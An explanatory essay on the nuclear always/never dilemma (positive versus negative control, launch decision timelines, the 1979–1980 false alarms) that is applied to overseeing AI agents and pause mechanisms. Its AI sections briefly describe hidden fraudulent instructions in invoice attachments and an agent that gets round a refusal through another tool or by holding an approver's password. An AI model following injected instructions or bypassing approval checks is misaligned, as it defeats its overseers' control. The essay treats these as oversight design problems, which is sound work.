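# Positive and negative control of AI systems when there is little time to decide

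## Positive and negative control, and what they mean for AI oversight

People in command of nuclear weapons pursue positive control and negative control at the same time. Positive control is the assurance that the forces will carry out an authorised action correctly and in time. Negative control is the assurance that the action will not happen by accident, by mistake or without authority. Measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other. The same conflict appears in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), now that AI systems carry out tasks themselves, such as paying bills or changing software, often faster than a person can check each step.

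The comparison with nuclear forces does not fit many AI systems well. A nuclear force has to be able to act, because an enemy who thinks it cannot act has a reason to attack. Switching off an AI assistant that drafts emails, by contrast, only delays some emails. The comparison fits systems that run defences or essential services much better.

### The two aims in nuclear command

In *Launch under Attack*, the political scientist John Steinbruner (1984) examined the strategy of firing missiles on warning that enemy missiles are on their way. He saw the pressure to adopt it as a sign of growing instability between the superpowers. Later usage often reserves "launch under attack" for cases where two independent kinds of sensor agree. Much of the strategy's appeal comes from a fear that the command system will not survive to give an order later. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*,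 Steinbruner (1986) estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of either side's arsenal would have been enough to disable the other's command system, even though many individual weapons would have survived.

Steinbruner wrote that the dominant objective in peacetime is to prevent the unauthorised use of even one weapon. Outside observers called this negative control, though the military did not normally use the term. But if military forces kept the same procedures in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat them by destroying the central authorities, since nobody else could release the weapons. Military organisations therefore also pursue positive control, which means ensuring that an authorisation reaches the units and that they act on it.

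A crisis shifts the balance from negative towards positive control, and Steinbruner doubted that anyone could fully manage the shift. Formal alert procedures determine part of the shift in advance, but the rest depends on how scattered commanders react to local events. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines on a large scale under its own rules of engagement, and the committee managing the crisis for the president did not know beforehand.

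Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the conflict its best-known name, the always/never dilemma. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that the country needs high assurance that it can always present a credible nuclear strike, and equally high assurance that no accidental or unauthorised use ever occurs. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, equates "always" with positive control and "never" with negative control.

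The definitions are nearly the same, but they differ in which failures they cover. Steinbruner's negative control concerns unauthorised use. Feaver's "never" adds accidents, such as a bomb that goes off when dropped. Hays defines negative control as ensuring that weapons are not used without explicit presidential authorisation. None of these wordings quite covers a president who orders a launch in good faith on a false warning. That order is authorised, and a force that carries it out promptly has shown excellent positive control. The definition at the head of this section includes mistakes because a decision made in a few minutes on bad evidence is one of the main things that can go wrong, with missiles and with AI.

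### What a code lock does to both aims

A code lock on a warhead shows how positive and negative control can conflict. The usual type, the permissive action link, keeps the weapon inert until somebody enters the right code. If only the head of government can release the code, a thief or a crew acting on its own cannot use the weapon, at least for a while. Narang (2019) points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that such locks have only ever offered delay ("NC3" is military shorthand for nuclear command, control and communications). But a loyal crew cannot use the weapon either if its capital has just been destroyed and its communication lines are dead.

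The obvious fix is to give a trusted officer the code in advance. In their 2017 chapter, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers explain that an officer who must be able to act after losing all contact with political leaders needs everything that a legitimate launch order requires, with no lock to prevent a launch. Such an officer can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command. The lock still stops a thief, but only the officer's own integrity prevents the officer from ordering an unauthorised launch.

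Timing makes this worse. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises anything. But the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when leaders most want to keep the war small.

Feaver's own examples suggest that not every safeguard involves this trade-off. American warheads contain sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change of altitude expected in an intended use. These sensors make an accident much less likely and, as long as they are reliable, take little away from "always". Better communications can help with both "always" and "never", and so can anything that gives leaders more time to think, which Feaver ranked among the wisest investments available, even at high cost. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon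 Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, defines "use control" as measures that both allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. The dilemma is therefore a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. It is most severe with devices like the code lock, because the person holding the weapon can't use it until a condition is met, and that condition may go unmet even when use is authorised.

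### Why deterrence demands "always"

Feaver offers a reason why states do not simply accept slower and safer weapons. If a rival thinks that a clever or massive first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a powerful incentive to strike first, and early, in any crisis that seems to be getting worse. By this reasoning, a force that errs too far towards "never" can make nuclear war more likely. The argument assumes that the rival calculates in this way and would notice the weakness. Still, it explains why governments spend so heavily on communications that might work after an attack.

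It also explains three terms for what a force does when orders stop arriving. A fail-safe force does not launch without an order. A fail-deadly force can still fire, because the people who hold the weapons are able to launch them without hearing from the centre. A force that fails impotent cannot respond even though its government needs it to, which is the outcome deterrence planners dread. A fail-safe missile and an impotent one may look identical from outside, since neither launches, but the failure is impotence only if someone with authority wanted a launch and could no longer bring it about.

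States that favour negative control have assertive command, in which the centre keeps the ability to act until late, while those that favour positive control have delegative command, in which people lower down already hold that ability. Narang places China near the assertive end, judging from open sources. British missile submarines are at the delegative end, since each carries everything its crew needs to launch. Narang argues more broadly that all states delegate eventually and differ mainly in when they do it. The security scholar Giles David Arceneaux argues that giving lower-level commanders this ability early in a crisis endangers stability.

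*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of the nuclear-armed states, separates the legal and political authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. In most of these states, the people with the authority rank much higher than the people with the ability. The rule that two people must act together divides the ability, so a lone officer has less chance of launching without an order from someone with the authority.

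An older use of "positive control" can mislead. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a scheme for the American bomber force called "Positive Control". According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, national authorities could send nuclear-armed bombers to orbit at "failsafe" points near Soviet territory and wait there for orders to bomb or to return. A crew that heard nothing did not attack, and in the usual telling it turned for home. In this section's terms, that rule is an example of negative control, because crews had to treat silence as a no. The scheme also served positive control, since bombers already in the air could escape a surprise attack on their bases.

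### From weapons to AI systems

Several authors have discussed the always/never dilemma in relation to AI, but they treat AI as a component of nuclear command and the weapon as the dangerous object. Hays asks how AI could speed up American command systems without weakening either kind of control. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) worries that a model trained on scarce or simulated data might misclassify an atmospheric disturbance as a missile launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends using AI for tasks such as planning and predictive maintenance while preserving human judgement in critical decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, reports a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch.

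Feaver and Geers come closer to AI oversight in general, because they extended the dilemma from missiles to the defence of computer networks and considered letting machines respond automatically. They concluded that it applies somewhat differently there than it does to nuclear weapons. Applying it to AI systems whose own conduct people want to control is an inference from this literature, as is the division into two cases that follows. Engineers who write about AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by planning steps and using software tools) describe many of the same mechanisms without the nuclear vocabulary.

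### When the controlled action is the AI system's own

For an AI agent that pays a small firm's invoices, positive control means that the agent pays each bill the manager approves on time, in the right amount and to the right account. Negative control means that it does not pay forged invoices, pay a bill twice, or obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an attached document.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for governing company AI agents, describes one way to do this. The model only proposes an action. Ordinary software outside the model then authorises the action, denies it, or refers it to a person for approval. If approval is needed, the software halts the run and saves its state until somebody decides. These checks must work even when the model is following the fraudster's hidden instruction, and the agent may not get round a refusal by trying another tool or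 another agent.

That arrangement is fail-safe because the disputed payment waits if the manager is on holiday. A firm tired of waiting could instead let payments go out unless somebody objects within an hour, which would be something like a fail-deadly system on a very small scale. The code lock's trade-off also applies here, since a lower threshold for asking the manager catches more forgeries but delays more honest bills. The manager may also approve a forgery, just as a president may believe a false warning, and the payment would then be authorised but wrong.

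The distinction between authority and ability applies well to AI oversight. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), who work for a security company, argue in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* that words such as "approved" and "privileged" don't specify which parties can actually cause a consequential action. They say a second approver adds no real separation if the first party can rewrite the approver's rule, supply all its inputs, disable it or bypass it. For example, if the invoice agent holds the administrator's password for the approvals software, it has the ability to act even though the manager has the authority.

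Ability can also pass to an AI system without anyone deciding to transfer it. This differs from the nuclear case, where Eisenhower gave written instructions to named commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an agent that seeks out information on its own initiative. By choosing which sources to query, the agent determines what information the commander has to reason with, and so gains a share in the decision. An everyday equivalent is an invoice agent that picks which bills look odd enough to show the manager.

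Another difference favours the overseers of AI, who can often measure how frequently a system errs. A government hopes never to launch its missiles, so it has no series of real launches from which to learn its error rate. An AI system may act thousands of times a day, which lets people measure "always" and "never" as rates. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an engineering method of hazard analysis to an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent must flag bomb plots in online chats. The agent can miss a real plot or raise a false alarm about an innocent conversation. Human controllers therefore sample both flagged and unflagged messages, since checking only the flagged ones would not reveal missed plots. This advantage shrinks for rare and catastrophic acts. A sample of ten thousand ordinary chats may contain no bomb plot, which would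 leave overseers with almost as little evidence as missile officers have.

### When the controlled action is the overseer's stop

The overseer's intervention also needs both kinds of control. For example, an online shop might have an AI assistant that grants refunds and a button that lets a supervisor pause it. Positive control over the pause means that when the assistant starts refunding anybody who asks, the supervisor presses the button and refunds stop in every open conversation before the money has gone. Negative control means that neither a software fault nor a rival flooding the shop with fake complaints on its busiest day can trigger the pause.

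Nuclear planners have faced this problem too. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed that a country should be able to destroy its own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. An enemy might learn to send the destruct signal and bring down a launch that the government had ordered, but Frankel held that designers could make the system secure against this.

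The stop and the assistant's work need separate treatment because the same pause affects a different kind of control in each. A pause that works when the supervisor needs it strengthens positive control over the stop and negative control over the assistant. A false pause is a failure of negative control over the stop, and it damages positive control over the assistant, whose legitimate refunds no longer go out. So a call for "more positive control" of an AI system could mean a more dependable worker or a more dependable off switch, and a designer who provides one may have done nothing for the other. Positive control over the stop also doesn't guarantee negative control over the assistant, because a stop can work exactly as designed and still come after the harm.

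How readily to stop an AI depends on how much harm a false stop would do, and this is where the limit on the nuclear analogy matters most. A false stop at the shop makes some customers impatient. The shop's supervisor can pause the AI on weak evidence, investigate and resume, which a missile commander can't do if an enemy is watching for a disabled force. For systems like the shop's, strongly favouring negative control over the AI seems right, and the lesson of deterrence mostly doesn't apply.

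When an AI system guards a network or balances a power grid, stopping it is harmful in itself, and an attacker who can trigger the stop has an easy way to cause that harm. In network defence, the damage is often done before commanders can gather evidence, so some automatic response looked inevitable to Feaver and Geers. But they thought advance authority much easier to justify for defensive measures than for a counterattack, because the effects of a cyber attack are often temporary and defenders can usually block malicious code without knowing who sent it or striking back. The same reasoning, extended here to AI, implies that an automatic system that isolates an infected computer deserves more latitude than one that shuts down a hospital's network.

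False stops can cause problems as they accumulate, even when each one does little harm. Feaver described a "paradox of control" in nuclear organisations, in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand. The same can happen outside nuclear organisations. If the refund assistant freezes every Saturday for no good reason, someone on the shop's staff will sooner or later disconnect the pause button, and the supervisor may not find out until it is needed.

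## Where the minutes go between a missile warning and a launch decision

A missile launched from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. One launched from a submarine near the American coast can take twelve minutes or less. The president gets only part of that time to decide on a response, because sensors must first detect the launch, officers must judge whether the warning is real, and missile crews need the last few minutes to carry out an order.

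### The steps from detection to impact

Two public accounts from the 1980s detail the American sequence. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the procedure to their fellow senators after a series of false alerts. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gave times for the steps. For a land-based missile with a thirty-minute flight, the steps are as follows.

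1. First detection: satellites pick up the heat of the burning rocket motor. A quick report goes out within 30 seconds, and a fuller one, with the probable launch point and direction, follows by about two minutes.
2. System evaluation: the warning system takes another 30 seconds or so to label the event a threat or no threat.
3. Missile display conference: duty officers at four command posts compare their displays and check with the sensor sites. Any of the four posts can call this conference.
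4. Second detection: ground radars pick up the missile itself, between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. Radar relies on a different physical effect from the satellites' heat sensors, so a natural event that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.
5. Threat assessment conference: more senior people join, among them the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They also begin to protect the forces, for example by preparing bombers for take-off.
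6. Missile attack conference: all the senior officials join, including the president. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, reports high or low confidence that the attack is real.
7. Last moment to order a launch: Marsh put this three minutes before impact, or six on less hopeful assumptions.
8. Impact.

In practice the steps overlap. The display conference starts before any radar has detected the missile, and the NORAD commander can call the threat assessment conference without a second detection if the ground site confirms that its sensor reported a launch.

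The conferences also filter warnings. Officers called 999 display conferences about possible threats between 1977 and 1983, according to NORAD figures that Marsh reproduced. Six of these led to a threat assessment conference and none to a missile attack conference, so the formal procedure never reached the president in those years.

### The time budget

The timeline comes down to a subtraction:

review window = time to harm − detection − assessment − communication − execution

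In Marsh's main estimates, the NORAD commander and the president share 22 minutes if the missile is land-based and 4 minutes if it is launched from a submarine. That time runs from the second detection to the last moment at which an order could still work. Marsh then varied the length of the steps to see how much time the president would have left. The table gives her figures in minutes, with communication and execution combined because she counted sending the order as part of carrying it out.

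| Case | Time to harm | Detection by both kinds of sensor | Assessment | Sending and executing the order | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, fast second detection | 30 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 21 |
| Land-based, slow second detection | 30 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 17 |
| Land-based, slow detection and slow launch | 30 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Submarine-launched, fast second detection | 12 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
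| Submarine-launched, slow second detection | 12 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3 | none |

A four-minute delay at the radar uses up about a fifth of the president's time to decide in the land-based case and all of it in the submarine case. The attacker can lengthen the delay by sending the missile on a low path, which keeps it out of the radar's view for longer. Firing from a submarine 500 miles away instead of 1,000 also shortens the flight, and Marsh found that this left no time for a decision.

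The three-minute estimate for execution holds only if no equipment fails and every officer acts at once. Marsh thought six minutes more realistic, because people who receive a real launch order may be shocked or refuse to believe it. A study by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, published by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed more time, with 11 minutes for the launch crews and another four to decode and transmit the command. Part of the 11 minutes came from an Air Force rule meant to stop any crew from firing before all the others were ready. If execution took 15 minutes, Marsh's 21 minutes would fall to nine. Bruce Blair, who served as a launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of launch on warning, told the Archive that the study was mistaken and that a launch took three minutes at most.

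The same subtraction works for an AI system. Suppose an AI agent will send a batch of payments at noon, and a fraud filter starts checking the batch at 11.40. The filter needs five minutes to flag a suspicious bill, a clerk needs six to check the account, reaching the manager takes three, and cancelling the batch takes one. That leaves the manager five minutes to decide. If the filter takes ten minutes, the manager has no time left. Unlike a country under missile attack, though, the firm can postpone the deadline by moving the payment run to one o'clock.

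### The president's own share

Most published estimates of the president's time are well below Marsh's. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that in some situations the briefing may last as little as 30 seconds, after which the president may have six minutes or less to decide. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's estimate of at most ten minutes for an attack by 100 Russian land-based missiles. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, cites expert estimates of less than ten minutes and quotes Ronald Reagan's complaint in his memoirs about having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis gives the lowest figure, estimating in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two to three minutes at best.

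These figures cover different periods. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, gives 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together, because it subtracts only the time needed to launch. Marsh's 17 to 21 minutes begin once the NORAD commander has made an assessment. Marsh does not subtract the time needed to wake the president, set up a secure line, explain the options or check the president's identity, so these figures are best read as an upper limit. Blair's six minutes start after the briefing. No one has measured the interval in a real attack, but under ten minutes looks more plausible for an attack by land-based missiles.

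The president may also have to decide with little advice. Blair reported that key advisers were often not notified in time, both in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean and other launches. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Blair added that presidents had by then received several warnings of ambiguous threats, because countries were launching more missiles and it had become harder to tell which were dangerous. A time budget that counts only minutes leaves out this problem, since a reviewer with ten minutes and no advice may do worse than one with five minutes and good advisers.

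### Trading evidence against time

The three launch policies differ in how much evidence the president waits for. Under launch on warning, as Marsh used the term, a report from one kind of sensor is enough if its ground site confirms it. Launch under attack requires both satellites and radars to report an attack. Under ride-out, the president waits until warheads have exploded. Other writers use the first two terms loosely, and the National Security Archive notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave them the same definition during the Cold War.

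Waiting for the second kind of sensor to confirm a land-based missile takes fairly little of the president's time, about three or four minutes out of twenty in Marsh's slow case, and it protects against a fault in a single set of sensors. The same wait can take all the available time if the missile is launched from a submarine, so a president who insists on two kinds of sensor may end up riding out the attack without having chosen to.

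Even when satellites and radars agree, they show only that missiles are on the way. Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out that neither can detect whether the warheads are armed. They therefore think "launch on warning" is a more honest name than "launch under attack". Knight-Boyle describes two further gaps. Some countries are developing missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the warning system cannot distinguish between the two. Some are also building gliders that change course after leaving the rocket, so warning crews would probably be unable to predict the target.

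Riding out the attack before launching resolves most of these uncertainties, because an explosion confirms that the attack is real and nuclear. In 1970, a US defence panel doubted that any president could be sure of an attack without such confirmation. But the country loses every missile hit in its silo, and may also lose the president or its communication lines.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) supports an intermediate policy called "decide under attack", first proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a strike for a later time and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact before then, the forces would carry out the order. This makes the force fail-deadly for a limited period. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which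 is that an attacker might feed the same false signal into several warning systems and then cut communications to block the cancellation. They think other communication channels would probably still work, since no real warheads would have landed.

Most AI systems can be paused on less evidence than a missile launch requires. A missile cannot be called back, so a warning from only one kind of sensor is poor grounds for launching it. A single monitor's report is enough to pause the online shop's refund assistant, because the supervisor can resume it later. Stronger evidence is needed when an AI system's emergency response does lasting damage. For example, a system that defends a company's network by erasing infected computers should wait for two independent signs of infection, as long as the infection won't spread further in the meantime.

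### Is the deadline real?

The time budget assumes that the United States would have to launch before the incoming warheads land. Critics deny this, and Montoya and Kemp tested the critics' argument by simulating Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, running each scenario 10,000 times. They assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly and that no explosion disabled the warheads arriving behind it. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 American missiles. An attack with every ballistic missile that Russia has deployed left about 102. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles.

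They then compared the surviving missiles with the targets. On their count, if the United States launched before impact, it would need about 300 of its 400 missiles to attack Russia's nuclear forces, leaving 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, those 300 would be aimed at weapons Russia had already used. The 102 surviving missiles could therefore cover the targets planned for the other 100. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, raised a similar objection in 1979, when he warned that missiles launched under attack would hit empty Soviet silos.

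Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) make the case for keeping the option in a study that the US Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government. They argue in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* that Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming strike if it can't count on catching the American missiles in their silos. They also discuss Steinbruner's worry that the command system might not survive to give an order later.

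Montoya and Kemp answer the deterrence argument by saying that the United States would retaliate for a real attack even without the option to launch early, so that option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This reply is strong if the United States can still retaliate after the attack. Their simulation shows that enough missiles would survive, but it does not model the command links, and a surviving missile is useless if no valid order can reach it. Steinbruner estimated that a small fraction of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, although his estimate dates from the 1980s.

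Some critics of launch on warning accept that the command system is weak. Blair called its vulnerability acute and thought repairing it should come before buying replacement missiles. He wanted to scrap the silo-based missiles, end launch on warning and rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for an order. Chambers and colleagues also want stronger command links, but they would keep the option of a prompt launch. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the risk of tempting an attacker by giving up that option is greater than the risk of launching on a false warning by keeping it.

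Montoya and Kemp also note that launching early would not stop warheads already in flight, so it could not reduce the deaths they cause. But there are other reasons for haste. Chambers and colleagues describe cases in which a president might want to destroy weapons an enemy had not yet fired, or to answer a limited nuclear strike in a regional war before the enemy struck again. The president might then have hours or days, and riding out the first attack would not remove the pressure to decide quickly.

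American policy has long not treated the deadline as binding. Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States did not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do. The Biden administration's 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, kept the ability to launch under attack but denied that a credible response depended on it. A president may therefore let the deadline pass and decide later.

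It is harder to say whether a president would feel free to do so. George Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that in practice the military had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair wrote that exercises still put the president under this pressure, which insiders call "jamming". Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 experts, reply that a launch is only one possible outcome and that the president can always wait. Both accounts may be right, because a president can feel pressed to launch even when the rules allow waiting.

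Much of the deadline for a launch decision comes from the choice to base missiles in silos. Because silos can't move, their missiles must be launched before an attack arrives or risk being destroyed, while missiles on a patrolling submarine don't face that choice. Deadlines in AI oversight often come from design choices too. For example, a firm that lets payments go out unless somebody objects within an hour has set that deadline itself, and could remove it for large payments.

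### Current practice in the United States, Russia and China

The American sequence is still basically the same. In Knight-Boyle's 2025 account, satellites give the first warning, ground radars give the second, and a conference starts with junior people and then brings in senior ones. But in a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president at once. When the president wants to discuss strike options, the emergency conference becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference".

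The president then proves their identity with a code on a plastic card, and the Pentagon's command centre can send the order about a minute later. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines need about 15 minutes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and only two crews need to agree to launch. This arrangement strongly favours positive control, because the missiles could still launch if six of the ten officers refused.

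These times closely match Marsh's budget. Knight-Boyle puts radar detection at about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch point. With ten minutes for detection, half a minute for assessment and three minutes for sending and executing the order, 16.5 of the thirty minutes remain. That is slightly less than in Marsh's slow case from forty years earlier. Knight-Boyle also notes that a president under severe time pressure might decide before the radar data arrive. The two-sensor rule therefore describes how the system is meant to work but does not bind the president.

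Modernisation may change some of these times. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that Strategic Command wants AI to speed up data processing while humans keep the final say over nuclear use. But a faster assessment gives the president more time only if the officers in between don't use up the minutes saved.

The Russian evidence is less direct. Saltini and colleagues describe both the American and Russian command systems as vast, decades old and built to serve a single decision-maker. The National Security Archive concluded that remarks by President Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest a policy of striking back on warning. Its account of the Soviet period indicates that officials at first ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were too poor. Blair argued that the policy became central once the sensors improved. An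 American decision to ride out attacks would not by itself give Russian leaders more time to review a warning, because that time depends on their own sensors and on how fast American missiles fly.

According to Saltini and colleagues, China has a much simpler command system and can add new technology quickly because it has no Cold War equipment to refit. That could shorten the time China needs for detection and assessment, but it does not show whether Chinese leaders would use the minutes saved to launch sooner or to check the warning for longer.

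## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995 and how they were caught

Between 1979 and 1995, warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia falsely reported several missile attacks. Four episodes from those years provide much of the evidence on how people use the few minutes they have to respond to a false warning. The American records are the best, because officials wrote secret memos within days or weeks, some with times to the minute. The evidence on the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995 comes mostly from later accounts by the people involved.

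### The test scenario of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the conference talk *Epic Incidents of History* (Travaglini, 2023). The fullest official account is a top-secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown explained that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake. NORAD's computers then automatically sent the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain.

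An officer at the Pentagon's command post called a threat assessment conference, the step below the one that includes the president. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Within a minute, officers at the command post and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the radars had detected none of these missiles and the warning satellites had reported no launches, though both were working. The officers could see this because some sensors sent their data straight to the command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers.

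Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing the screens were. The data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack, so studying the screens more closely would not have helped much. The officers had to check them against other information.

By Brown's account, the warning was judged false less than six minutes after the first alarm; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. As a rough estimate from Marsh's time budget, allowing three minutes to carry out an order, the president would have had 19 to 21 minutes from the first alarm to respond to land-based missiles, but only one to three to respond to missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive headed a 2020 document release with the claim that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown and the Historical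 Foundation both report the opposite conclusion, and nobody called the missile attack conference that would normally follow a finding of attack.

NORAD launched ten fighters before the alarm was over, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that the nuclear forces did not go on higher alert, but Kimball writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Arms Control Association, 2019) that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's memo deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the event, although he also had a reason to make the system look sound.

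Nobody told Carter or Brown at the time. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was alarmed that the world could be on "the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing, and he complained in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) forwarded to Carter. The complaint has some force, because if a warning is real, a president who hears of it late has less time to decide. But an earlier call could have told Carter only about a display that the sensors contradicted.

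How the scenario reached the live system is still uncertain. In Travaglini's reconstruction, officers preparing a test tried to load a tape marked as test data, but the playback device failed to connect properly. They then tried a tape without the marking, and the device transmitted it, though there is no evidence that anyone commanded it to. By coincidence, a satellite circuit dropped out, which connected the device to a backup line, and the scenario's numbering continued from the last real message. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, wrote that investigators had failed to reproduce the fault in four months, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

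Brown nevertheless told Carter that such an incident could not recur, because staff could no longer connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two further cases of test data appearing as real, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The new precautions had not kept test data out of the live system, but they had made the mistake easy to spot. All the officers had had three days' notice of the test, so they recognised the error at once.

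### The faulty chip of June 1980

Another fault appeared less than three months later. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. The main alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. The memo and Hart and Goldwater's report give the following sequence, timed from the first false display.

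- 0 minutes: SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles. The number rises after 18 seconds and quickly reaches 200. NORAD tells SAC by telephone that it sees no missiles.
- Under 2 minutes: SAC orders its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.
- 6 minutes: SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the early-warning radars.
- 12 minutes: the Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles. The duty officer calls a missile display conference, and soon the screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed.
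- Later: the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and NORAD confirms that there is no attack.
- 32 minutes: the conference ends. SAC ends its alert a minute later.

The cause was a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, to check that the lines were working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

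Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they recognized the error because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. These clues convinced the officers within minutes, but the formal process took 32 minutes, about two minutes longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive. The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the data as false. They asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data, when the risk would have been missing the attack rather than raising a false alarm.

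NORAD then installed a program to catch the fault and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the source. On the afternoon of 6 June the false numbers came back, and the program did not stop them. SAC's displays showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC again told crews to start their engines. The Pentagon called a display conference two minutes after the first false display. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes.

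Even the good records disagree in places. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, puts the start of the 6 June alarm about ten minutes later than Hart and Goldwater do. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference that day. Odom's White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that the alarm stayed below that level, and Budura's chronology agrees.

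### Did anyone wake Zbigniew Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, retold it in a 1996 memoir as Brzezinski had told it to him. At three in the morning, Odom phoned Brzezinski to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, he raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

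The National Security Archive dated the story of the three calls to 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) also reported that the missiles appeared on screens at 3 a.m. that day. But officers dismissed that alarm in six to eight minutes, which leaves little time for three calls. According to a press summary from the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defence officials said the alarm was not urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive suspected in 2012 that these officials had hidden the call from reporters.

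Kimball instead dates the call to 3 June 1980. That date fits the hour of the call better. It also fits Odom's part in it better, because Odom monitored the Pentagon's conference that night and called it "eerie". But Kimball still attributes the alarm to simulation software, which caused the November alarm. Also, every command post was already convinced that the data were false by the time the Pentagon convened the threat assessment conference on 3 June.

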